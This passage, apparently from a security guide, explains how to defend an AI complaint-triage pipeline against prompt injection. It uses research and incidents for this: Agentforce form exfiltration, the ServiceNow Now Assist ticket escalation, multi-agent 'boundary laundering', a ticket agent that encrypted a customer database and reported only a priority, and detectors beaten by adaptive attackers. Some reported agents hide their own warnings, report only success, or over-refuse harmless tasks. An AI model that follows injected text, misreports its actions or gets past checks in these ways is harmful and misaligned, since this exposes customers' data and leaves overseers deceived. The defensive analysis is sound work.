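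Isbarov and colleagues then changed the workflows' settings, one at a time and in combination, and repeated the nine attacks that came through pull requests. They also checked how many of five legitimate review tasks the model could still complete.

| Setting | Legitimate tasks completed (of 5) | Successful attacks (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 | 9 |
| Repository token not left on disk | 5 | 6 |
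| Restricted tools | 4 | 5 |
| Markdown files, including instruction files, removed first | 4 | 3 |
| Model may advise but not merge code | 4 | 9 |
| Only trusted authors can trigger the model | 4 | 0 |
| Token, tool and Markdown settings together | 4 | 2 |
| Those three plus trusted authors only | 3 | 0 |

GitHub's standard step for copying a project's code onto the machine also saves the repository token to disk, where a hijacked model may be able to read it. One line in the configuration prevents this, and it was the only improvement without a drawback. Restricting the tools stopped the thefts that relied on a shell, but it also blocked one legitimate task that needed one.

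Neither setting affected the four attacks on the model's judgement. In those attacks, the attacker only wanted the reviewer to say nothing about a flaw, which requires no tools. Removing the right to merge code did not improve the reviews either, although it did prevent the model from merging a bad change by itself. The complaint desk's priorities have the same weakness, since a wrong label is also a failure of judgement. The setting that stopped every attack turned strangers away, which a complaint desk cannot do.

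The last type of attack tried to raise the operator's bill. A maximum-length description containing a request that kept the model working cost the operator $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. A desk that pays per token should limit the length of submissions before the model reads them.

The researchers also checked whether simulations could replace live tests. They ran 69 attack cases, 14 of which had succeeded on the real platform, in three simulated test environments. AgentDojo, the best of the three, missed ten of the 14, and the other two missed all 14, mainly because the simulated machines had no credentials stored on disk. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight attacks that the real platform blocked. A diagram of the complaint desk could likewise miss attacks that would work or suggest ones that would fail, so its operator needs to test a working copy.

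These counts come from attacks that the researchers chose, so they are weak evidence of how often real attackers succeed. An attack that failed in all five runs could still work up to 43% of the time. For Gemini, the researchers changed the workflow's trigger so that outsiders' proposals could run with access to secrets. One of the thefts required this change. GitHub and the three AI companies received details of the flaws before publication and may have changed their products since.

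### Agentforce and the public enquiry form

Security researchers have found the same combination in sales software. Companies keep customer records in Salesforce, and its Agentforce product lets language model agents work on those records. Companies can also put a Web-to-Lead form on their website. Whatever a stranger types into the form becomes a Salesforce record, which an agent may read later.

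*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at Zenity Labs used this form to submit an enquiry with hidden instructions. The agent that processed it used its search tool to collect company names and deal sizes from the company's records. The data then left through a channel that Salesforce's filter on outgoing links failed to catch. No employee had to click anything, and the attacker never logged in. Zenity noted that an attacker could have requested anything the search tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts.

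Zenity reported the weaknesses in June 2026. Salesforce finished fixing the filter on August 18, and Zenity published its findings on September 24 under the name SalesBleed.

Salesforce added the filter after researchers showed in 2025 that an Agentforce agent could send lead data to a server they controlled. According to Willison (2025), Salesforce first corrected an outdated list of permitted sites and then introduced Trusted URLs, which was meant to keep agents from producing links to sites that no administrator had approved. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Capsule Security found that attackers could use public forms to extract data from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches.

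Salesforce's repairs in 2025 and August 2026 closed routes by which data could leave, but neither, as reported, reduced what an agent could read. A company whose agent can search every account still relies on the filter to block every such route, and researchers got past that filter within a year.

### A credential for one case and one customer

Limiting what the model can read is more dependable, because data that never reaches the model cannot leak from it. Usually, the model's software has one login to the customer database that works for every account, so the complaint desk's database would return a neighbour's account simply because the login is valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

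A safer lookup works as follows:

1. The customer logs in before submitting, and the intake code stores his verified customer number with the case.
2. Another program issues a credential for this case alone. It allows the holder to read a few listed fields of this customer's records, and it expires when triage ends.
3. The triage model asks for, say, the delivery history. Its request has no space for an account number, so the desk's software supplies the number from the login.
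4. The database checks the credential and refuses any request that goes beyond it.

The submission may still name the neighbour's account and lead the model to request it, but the model's output cannot change whose records come back. The capabilities that Hardy preferred would have protected Tymshare's compiler in much the same way.

Steps 3 and 4 protect against different failures. If a programmer later adds a search tool that accepts account numbers, step 3 no longer helps, but the database still won't return the neighbour's records. If a mistake makes the credentials too broad, the fixed lookup still retrieves only the customer's own records. Neither step helps if the attacker has stolen the customer's password. These conclusions are inferred from how the parts work, since none of the studies described here measured how such credentials perform in a triage pipeline.

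The main drawback is for people who cannot log in or who write about someone else's affairs. A daughter may complain for her elderly father, a passer-by may smell gas outside a stranger's house, and a customer may be writing because he is locked out of his account. An email address is poor proof of identity, since senders can forge it. The desk can still sort these submissions by their text, but it must do so without records or ask an employee to look them up. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 daily submissions come from people who have not logged in, and one in ten of those needs a record for correct sorting (both shares are invented). At three minutes each, the lookups would take staff 20 hours a day, far less than the 500 hours needed to sort everything by hand.

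The model also can no longer compare accounts. With access to all of them, it might notice that twenty households in one street have reported the same power cut. Ordinary code can partly make up for this by giving the model a count of recent reports from the area, without names or account details. Attackers can inflate the count with false reports, so it should be only one of several reasons for raising a priority.

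### Shells, shared storage and outgoing channels

Sorting a complaint means filling in three fields, which doesn't require a shell. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". But removing the shell makes unexpected tasks harder. If a customer attaches photographs in an unusual format, a model with a shell might find a way to convert them. Without one, the desk needs a converter for each file type, running on a machine with no access to customer data, and cases with unsupported file types have to wait for a person. Khan recommends that Cline give a triage model only the ability to read files and make the few GitHub requests it needs.

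Shared storage is harder to find than an unnecessary tool, because it may not appear in any list of permissions. The operator has to check which other programs read what the triage job writes. At the complaint desk, this could include a folder of attachments that the refund program also opens, or notes that the model keeps from one case to the next. Jobs with more authority should load their files from a source that the triage job cannot write to. For Cline, this adds a few minutes of build time to each release. Erasing the model's notes after each case is a bigger drawback for the complaint desk, because the model then has no record of earlier complaints from someone who writes every week. The database can supply the customer's own case history under the case's credential, which would replace most of the lost information.

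Limits on outgoing channels add a second barrier. The desk can send replies only to the contact address already on the customer's account, remove any link or image that a model wrote, and show case files to staff as plain text. It can also deny the triage model all access to the web. Some replies need a link, for example to a parcel's tracking page, so the desk's code would have to insert it from an approved list, which has to be kept up to date. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* (2025) reports that when Salesforce began to enforce Trusted URLs in September 2025, administrators had to enter every external site their agents used or risk a disruption of service. The security company PromptArmor points out that filtering links covers only one channel, and that an agent's tool calls need other defences, such as a person's approval.

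The desk's job is to answer submitters, so it cannot block replies to stop data from leaking through them. If the case file contains the wrong records when the drafting model starts work, the model could include an account balance in an ordinary sentence, which a link filter will not stop.

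## How a less privileged stage passes an attack to a more privileged one

The complaint desk's drafting model never opens a customer account, and after the changes described above, the triage model receives only a few fields from one. A submitter who takes over the triage model therefore gains very little directly, but can still attack the next stage, which takes the triage model's output as input. If the triage model writes a summary, a case note or a request for help, that text can contain the submitter's instruction, and the stage that reads it may have permissions that the triage model lacks.

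Suppose the desk adds a refund model, which can pay out up to £200 (an invented limit) and reads case notes instead of complaints. An attacker submits a complaint containing an instruction to pay a refund. The triage model cannot pay anyone, but it follows the instruction as far as it can by writing in its case note that the customer is owed £200. The note reaches the refund model in the desk's own format and appears to be an internal recommendation, so the attacker can now influence a model that can make payments.

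The handoff changes the apparent source of an instruction, so training a model to rank instructions by source doesn't help much. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes this in coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code. When the main agent delegates a task to a sub-agent, text that the main agent found in a tool's output can reach the sub-agent as an instruction from its user.

Where an instruction appears also affects how often a model follows it. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's documentation as when it was in a code or data file. The test involved programming projects, but models may well also follow an instruction more often in an internal case note than in a web form.

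*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that protecting each agent separately does not solve the problem. Its test system had a database agent, a messaging agent and an orchestrator, which is a model that assigns work to the others. All three ran GPT-5.2 and used CaMeL, a design that hides outside text from the model that plans an agent's actions (see "Keeping submitted text away from the model that holds authority"). A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications, and the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

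The database agent and the orchestrator took the same steps they would have taken without the attack. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words and sent the data to both people. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that if agents can include tool results in their requests to one another, and one tool returns untrusted data, then there is some user request for which that data can change another agent's plan.

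### The Now Assist case

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks, and Now Assist is its set of language model agents. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published a test by its researcher Aaron Costello, in which a single help desk ticket exposed another ticket that its author had no right to read:

1. An ordinary user, who could create tickets but not read other people's, opened a ticket. Its description field contained instructions to copy another ticket's contents into this one.
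2. An administrator started an agent whose job was to read and categorise tickets, and the agent read the description.
3. Now Assist looked for an agent that could do what the text demanded. It found one that could read, create and update many kinds of record.
4. The agents copied the protected ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, with the administrator's permissions.
5. The ordinary user opened his own ticket and read the result.

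ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello's text caused an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role or to email record contents to an outside address.

The default settings let the two agents find each other without anyone connecting them. Agents can find each other if the underlying model supports discovery, if they belong to the same team and if each is marked as discoverable. Both available models supported discovery, and publishing agents to the same channel put them in one team and made them discoverable.

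No access check failed either. ServiceNow's controls stopped the ordinary user from opening the protected ticket himself. But by default, the agents run with the permissions of whoever started them, and the administrator could read both tickets.

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as intended. It updated its documentation to explain the risk and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, emailed customers about it. Discovery was still on by default when that article appeared. Costello told The Hacker News that the default configuration caused the problem, not a bug in the AI, and he thinks companies should have to turn the feature on. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow did patch a separate flaw that let outsiders impersonate users.

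ServiceNow has a reasonable case for agent discovery, since several specialised agents may do a job better than one agent with every tool. But the administrator only wanted a ticket categorised and had no reason to think that this would let the ticket's author act with the administrator's authority.

AppOmni recommends four measures:

- Supervised execution for any tool that changes records or sends email, so that a person confirms each action before it happens.
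- Leaving off a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one of them does. It is off by default.
- Separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs.
- Monitoring for agents that depart from their original task. AppOmni sells a product for this, so it has an interest in the advice.

Separate teams address the cause most directly, because a categorising agent that is alone in its team has no other agents to call on. Human supervision covers more kinds of attack but slows the work. Its effectiveness depends on what the person sees before confirming, which is covered in "Sending decisions to human reviewers".

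The problem affects more than one supplier. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a search agent that could not control locks itself. Text in the content it retrieved could lead it to send a request for action to a smart-lock agent, which trusted the request.

### Experiments with several agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested the software frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT with models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families. A user asked the system to open a web page, which contained a false status message. The agent that opened the page reported the message as the result of its own work, and the system then ran the attacker's code. The code ran in 45% to 64% of runs, averaged across models, depending on the framework and how it chose the next agent. Ordinary injected instructions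 worked in at most 1% of runs.

A model's caution poorly predicted the behaviour of systems built on it. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user directly asked it to, yet systems built on it ran the code in 58% to 90% of the attacks. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported only success. The orchestrator never received the warnings and told the agent to run the code.

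*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et al., 2025) compared three ways of delivering the same malicious command to 18 models. Seventeen models ran it when it came from a user, 15 when it was hidden in a retrieved document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on from such a document. Llama 4 ran it only when it came from another agent.

These figures overstate how often an attack would work, because one success in up to 18 runs was enough to count a model as vulnerable. The experiment's design also partly produced the obedience it measured, since the second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions. But later stages in many real pipelines have much the same job.

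*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sent emails. The database held a public table of employees and a private table of their social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when a privileged user was asking. The attacker wrote text into the public table and waited for a privileged user to ask an unrelated question. Naik and colleagues suggest that a real attacker could plant such text by submitting a complaint that the company's software files automatically.

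In a successful attack, the database agent read the planted text and fetched the private numbers. The orchestrator accepted the database agent's request to send them out, and the email agent sent them to the attacker. The table shows how many user queries a successful attack took on average, with the same model in all three roles. The ranges cover databases of three sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows the database's structure | Attacker does not know it |
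|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, otherwise no leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

A resistant orchestrator gave little protection when the agents below it were less resistant. When Claude Sonnet 4 directed agents running GPT-4.1-mini, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, and Claude relayed it. With the roles reversed, the system leaked in only two of six settings, after an average of 84 queries in one and 250 in the other. This suggests that the complaint desk should use its most resistant model for triage, even though triage handles the most text and so costs the most to upgrade.

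Naik and colleagues also tested the database agent with and without an orchestrator above it, using an attack that had to copy the private data into the public table. When the attacker did not know the database's structure, adding an orchestrator made GPT-4.1 leak about three to five times as often. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked without an orchestrator, but leaked once in every 78 to 500 queries with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked somewhat less often with the orchestrator, so an extra stage can increase or reduce leaks depending on the model.

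Newer models do better on fixed tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues took a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks and split the tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. They then ran 949 attacks on each model without CaMeL. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1% against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 0% against GPT-5.5.

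Two of the low attack success rates may be misleading. Flash Lite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to complete the attacker's tasks either, and Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 87% of ordinary tasks, so inability is a less likely explanation for its low rate. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that result as immunity, because attackers who adapted their text had some success against every leading model in a large public competition.

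### The taint rule

Under the taint rule, an output is no more trustworthy than the least trusted input that influenced it. A taint label marks data that derives from an untrusted source. At the complaint desk, almost everything in a case file should carry this label, but an ordinary database would drop it early on.

| Item | What influenced it | Under the taint rule | What the database records |
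|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | The submitter | Untrusted | Received by public web form |
| Delivery dates | The desk's own systems | Trusted | Company record |
| Summary | The submission, the delivery dates, the operator's instructions | Untrusted | Internal note by the triage system |
| Priority | The same inputs as the summary | Untrusted | A value in a field |
| Draft reply | The whole case file | Untrusted | Draft by the reply system |

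The desk loses the label when it saves the summary as an internal note. The note's author field names the program that wrote the summary but not the submitter whose text shaped it. A drafting model told to rely on internal notes will then rely on the submitter. The same note may reappear months later in the customer's case history, when nobody remembers where it came from.

Company records can also contain outside text. A customer's account may include delivery instructions that the customer typed, so the label should apply to individual fields, not whole records.

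The desk's code has to attach the label, because a hijacked triage model could describe its own summary as checked. If the model's input contained a submission, the code marks everything the model wrote as tainted, without having to interpret the text.

Some influence is harder to track. Suppose the code adds a standard note, "send an engineer today", whenever a summary mentions gas. The submitter caused the note to appear, even though the desk wrote every word of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the software they extended can miss such dependencies.

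With a strict label, a desk that refused to act on anything tainted could not act on any complaint. The desk therefore has to decide what each stage may do with tainted data. A priority chosen from four fixed values may be wrong, but unlike a free-text summary, it cannot carry an instruction to the next model. The refund model could accept a tainted category while taking the amount owed from the payment records.

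### Agents that approve one another's requests

Many organisations require two people for a risky action. For example, one clerk requests a payment and another approves it. This separation of duties works because a fraudster has to deceive or recruit both. Two models offer much less protection if they process the same text or if one relies on the other's account of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of attacks fool the triage model and 10% fool the refund model. If the failures were independent, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But if the text that fools one always fools the other, 10% still get past both, and the second approval stops no additional attacks. Two copies of one model reading the same complaint are close to this case. If the refund model reads only the triage model's note, it may lack the information it needs to disagree.

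*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records a run in which an attack passed from a less privileged stage to a more privileged one. A user asked for programming advice from a web page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. The orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, assigned one agent to do the task and another to verify the result. The first agent deleted the file. The verifier confirmed that the page covered the right topics, but it also carried out the deletion instruction. The orchestrator accepted both responses and gave the user a summary that did not mention the missing file. This run shows that a verifier can check an answer correctly and still follow an injected instruction, but one run cannot show how common this is.

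*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline in which a Researcher gathered information, a Validator approved or refused a task, and an Executor carried it out. The Researcher and Validator ran Gemma 4. When a retrieved document contained a forged approval, the Validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the forgery also led it to block about half of the legitimate ones. A filter that removed such claims reduced the share of legitimate tasks blocked to 7%, although the Validator then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks.

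Safin and colleagues also replaced the Validator with a program that forged approvals. Every unsafe task then reached execution, because the Executor had relied entirely on the Validator. When they added ordinary code that compared each action with a written policy, none reached execution, even though the Validator was still compromised. A desk's second check therefore needs to be something the submission cannot influence, such as a payment record or code of this kind (covered in "Turning model output into proposals that separate code checks and applies").

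### What has to travel with a handoff

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a restriction can be lost when one agent passes a task to another. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the orchestrator passes that task to a finance agent without saying that the user allowed only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts its request. The service can identify the calling agent but cannot detect that the request originated in an email.

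To prevent this, the desk's code should attach three things to every handoff:

- The source, meaning the original submission and each stage that has handled the text since.
- The taint label, which the receiving stage must copy to its own output.
- The original requester's permissions, which limit what later stages may do for this case even if their own permissions are wider.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds that each agent's authority should be cryptographically traceable to a person who granted it. The record then shows whether an agent received its authority for the current task or happened to have it.

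*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) proposes that an agent act with its user's permissions instead of its own, so that it cannot become a confused deputy. This would not have stopped the attack on the Now Assist agents, because they already acted with their user's permissions and the user was an administrator who could read the protected ticket.

The ticket's author had no such right. The rule that David C endorses applies here because it limits a model to the permissions of any party whose information it is processing. At the complaint desk, a model working on a case should therefore have only the permissions shared by the submitter, the employee who started the model and the model itself. If a specialist asks a model to summarise a complaint, the model should not use the specialist's wider access while processing the submitter's text.

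This restriction will sometimes be inconvenient. A specialist investigating a parcel delivered next door by mistake may need the neighbour's delivery record, which the model cannot fetch while it is reading the complaint. The specialist has to look up the record himself and keep it out of any file that the drafting model will read.

Signed messages help less than they may seem to. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a pipeline of six agents on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They report that attacks through messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts without signatures and a record of each message's origin, and in 2.8% with them. They used a fixed set of attack texts and reported the highest rate among the three models, all of which are now old.

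A signature stops an outsider from forging a message, but the desk's software would sign whatever a hijacked triage model wrote. Safin and colleagues found that signed approvals stopped no attacks when the attacker had the signing key. A genuine signature on the refund note would show only that the triage model wrote it, so the refund code would still have to check whether this customer is owed £200.

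## Why a single-model pipeline can fail without notice

In a simpler design than the complaint desk's, one model reads the submission, chooses a priority, fetches records, updates the case and writes a one-line explanation. The operator has fewer parts to maintain and no handoffs through which an attack could spread. But a successful injection influences the decision, the action and the explanation, and no other component has read the submission.

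The result can be a silent failure, a wrong or hijacked decision that produces normal-looking output and raises no alarm. Suppose the contractor who has to report his own fault gets the model to mark his report as a duplicate. The model returns a valid category, a valid priority and an explanation that the report matches an earlier one. The desk's software confirms that the fields contain allowed values and that the model has permission to write them. A supervisor who opens the case later reads the explanation and probably accepts it.

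A model's explanation of its decision is weak evidence that the decision was sound, because the model generates the explanation from the same text as the decision, including any injected text. Asking the model to justify its choice or rate its confidence therefore does not provide an independent check.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks stay hidden. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. For most tasks, an attack counted only if the model took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. In one task, which resembled suppression at the complaint desk, the attack had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

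Success rates for the models, all from 2025, ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When an attack caused the harmful action, the reply also met the conditions roughly half the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a quarter of the time for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for a single attempt because the participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause.

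### The ticket agent that encrypted a customer database

In 2026, the security company Trend Micro, publishing as TrendAI, demonstrated a silent failure in a triage pipeline. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes an agent whose only job was to read new support tickets and give each a priority. The agent ran on GPT-4o inside OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It could read and write a standard customer database, and a scheduled task started it at regular intervals without human involvement.

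1. The attacker submitted a ticket through the public support form, with instructions in the description field.
2. The scheduled task started the agent, which read the ticket.
3. The agent switched on the database's own encryption functions and encrypted every customer's email address with a passphrase from the ticket.
4. It then did its real job and set the ticket's priority.
5. The operator received one sentence, saying that the latest ticket now had priority 3.

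Logins by email, password resets and messages to customers all stopped working. The operator had instructed the agent not to explain its database operations, so the operator was partly responsible for the uninformative message.

| Control | What it checks | What the attack looked like there |
|---|---|---|
| Web application firewall | Incoming traffic, for known attack patterns | A support ticket in plain text |
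| Container sandbox | Whether a program stays within its own environment | An agent calling its approved tools |
| Access rules | Whether an account may use a table | An account using tables it had permission to read and write |
| Anti-malware software | New files and processes | Nothing, because the encryption functions belonged to the database |

Park adds in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* that ordinary monitoring has nothing unusual to flag when every step uses the agent's own credentials, because the audit log shows an authorised account taking authorised actions.

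TrendAI reproduced the attack with six models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and with two other agent programs, so a quirk of one product is unlikely to explain it. However, the researchers built the target themselves, needed seven versions of the text, and give no success rate. The models' suppliers have since released newer ones. Trend Micro sells security products, so it has an interest in showing that existing controls fail.

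TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* is only partly convincing about access rules. The agent did have permission to change email addresses, but an agent that sets priorities doesn't need it. The paper recommends an account that can write only to the priority column. With that account, the database would have rejected the encryption and could have logged the rejection. The attacker could still have made the agent set a wrong priority without anyone noticing.

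In two other demonstrations, stolen data ended up in a valid field. In one, a support agent copied login tokens into a comment that the submitter could read, although the agent's database connection was supposed to be read-only. The connecting software had a publicly known flaw, and its packaged version was downloaded more than 100,000 times before Docker, its host, removed it in early 2026. In the other, an agent extracted details from passports for a bank's identity checks. Hidden text in one passport image led it to copy other customers' details into the attacker's record, and the confirmation page then showed them to the attacker.

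For the passport case, TrendAI tried 200 texts on each of 13 models. Most major suppliers had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one text. This result shows that the weakness is widespread, but it does not measure how often an attack would succeed.

### What a second check and an audit would catch

Suppose 200 of the complaint desk's 10,000 daily submissions are hostile and 5% of those attacks succeed. With no further check, 10 hijacked cases pass each day. (All the desk's figures in this section are invented, and 5% is less favourable than the 1% assumed earlier.)

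A checker model reads each submission and the triage model's decision, and can object to the decision. If ten submissions hijack the triage model each day and the checker misses 10% of them, one gets through. If the checker shares the triage model's weaknesses and misses 80%, eight get through.

Both checkers might score well in an ordinary test. A checker that missed eight of the ten hijacked cases and two of the other 190 attacks would still detect 95% of all hostile submissions. The desk needs the checker for attacks that have already fooled the triage model, so it has to test the checker on those.

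The desk could also have people audit a random 1% of cases, which is 100 a day. At three minutes each, this takes five hours of staff time a day. If the auditors recognise every hijacked case they read, the chance that they catch at least one of the day's ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, so the first catch takes about 10 days on average. They have a 5% chance of finding nothing in a month.

Because each case has a 1% chance of being in the audit sample, about 100 hijacked cases will have occurred, on average, by the time auditors catch the first one. This average is the same whether the attacker succeeds ten times a day or once a week. A random audit can therefore reveal a continuing campaign but will almost certainly miss a single buried complaint. If auditors recognise only half of the hijacked cases they read, the average rises to 200. That could easily happen if they read only the model's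 summary and not the original submission.

The desk could improve its odds of catching an attack by auditing more of the cases where a mistake does the most harm, such as those the model closed or gave the lowest priority. An attacker trying to suppress a case cannot avoid this group, because he wants the case to end up there. The desk would then give less attention to other kinds of hijacking.

### How often models make the same mistakes

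Most evidence on shared errors comes from models that answer questions or grade text, with no attacker involved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. An operator who buys the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make the same mistakes.

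Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence related to another in 1,000 pairs. He measured the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always err together. It was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, with *k* for the number of models and ρ for the correlation:

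*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. The majority vote was no better than the best single model. Kohli deliberately included pairs that people disagree about, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion, but he found similar results on a task where the panel was right 93% of the time.

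The benefit of changing supplier varies between studies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found no such benefit among leading models that judged which of two answers was better. The correlation was 0.42 between models from different suppliers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

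Suppose the complaint desk's triage model and checker each fail on 5% of attacks. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss 5% of the hijacked cases. With a correlation of 0.42, it would miss 5% + 0.42 × 95%, or about 45%, so four or five of the ten hijacked cases would pass each day. This assumes that the models' failures under attack are as correlated as their ordinary errors, which none of these studies tested.

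Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a small model used as a checker might object to many correct decisions. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of independent votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

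The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues offers more direct evidence, because it tried 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models. Between 44% and 81% of them succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. A checker weaker than the triage model will therefore miss many of the attacks that beat the triage model, while a stronger one may catch most of them. Triage is still the better place for the desk's strongest model, because a checker that flags an attack after the triage model has copied records is too late.

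Even a second copy of the same model would catch some attacks, since an attack that succeeds once doesn't succeed every time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again, but not all.

Using different models can also catch failures that a single check misses. *PlanFlip* (2026) tested attacks on the plans that groups of agents make. On DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, one check on the agents' goals detected none of the hijacked runs, while comparing the plans of different models detected all of them. The detection rate does not measure how many plans that were not hijacked such a comparison would flag.

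### Detectors and attackers who adapt to them

An injection detector is a kind of checker that costs less to run, a small model trained only to label text as an attack or as harmless. The operator can use it to screen every submission before the triage model reads it, without changing anything else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested four such detectors against an automated attacker that saw the detector's score after each attempt and tried again. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% against the fourth. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. A submitter to the complaint desk never sees a score, so he would probably succeed less often. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses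 Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks defeated all eight defences tested.

Detectors' results vary widely even against attackers who don't adapt. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on three collections of text. AgentDojo contains the data that an office or banking assistant would read, τ-bench contains customer-service records from a shop and an airline, and BIPIA contains emails, tables and code. To compare the detectors fairly, Liu adjusted each one so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, then counted the attacks it caught. The table shows the results for six of the detectors, along with their false alarms at the normal setting.

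| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo (%) | False alarms, τ-bench (%) | Attacks caught, AgentDojo (%) | Attacks caught, τ-bench (%) | Attacks caught, BIPIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
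| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo, where it also gave a harmless password confirmation the maximum attack score. Liu attributed such differences to the form of the training texts. PIGuard's developers trained it on complete BIPIA examples, while Horizon-Labs trained on the kind of data that agents read. Detector performance also varies with subject matter. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that one detector caught only 43.5% of attacks in text about computer code and raised more false alarms on legal text.

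A complaint desk therefore can't choose a detector from a published ranking. It has to test the candidates on its own past submissions and count the false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector would flag 98 of the 9,800 harmless submissions each day, and staff would need about five hours to check them. At 30%, it would flag 2,940, which would take 147 hours.

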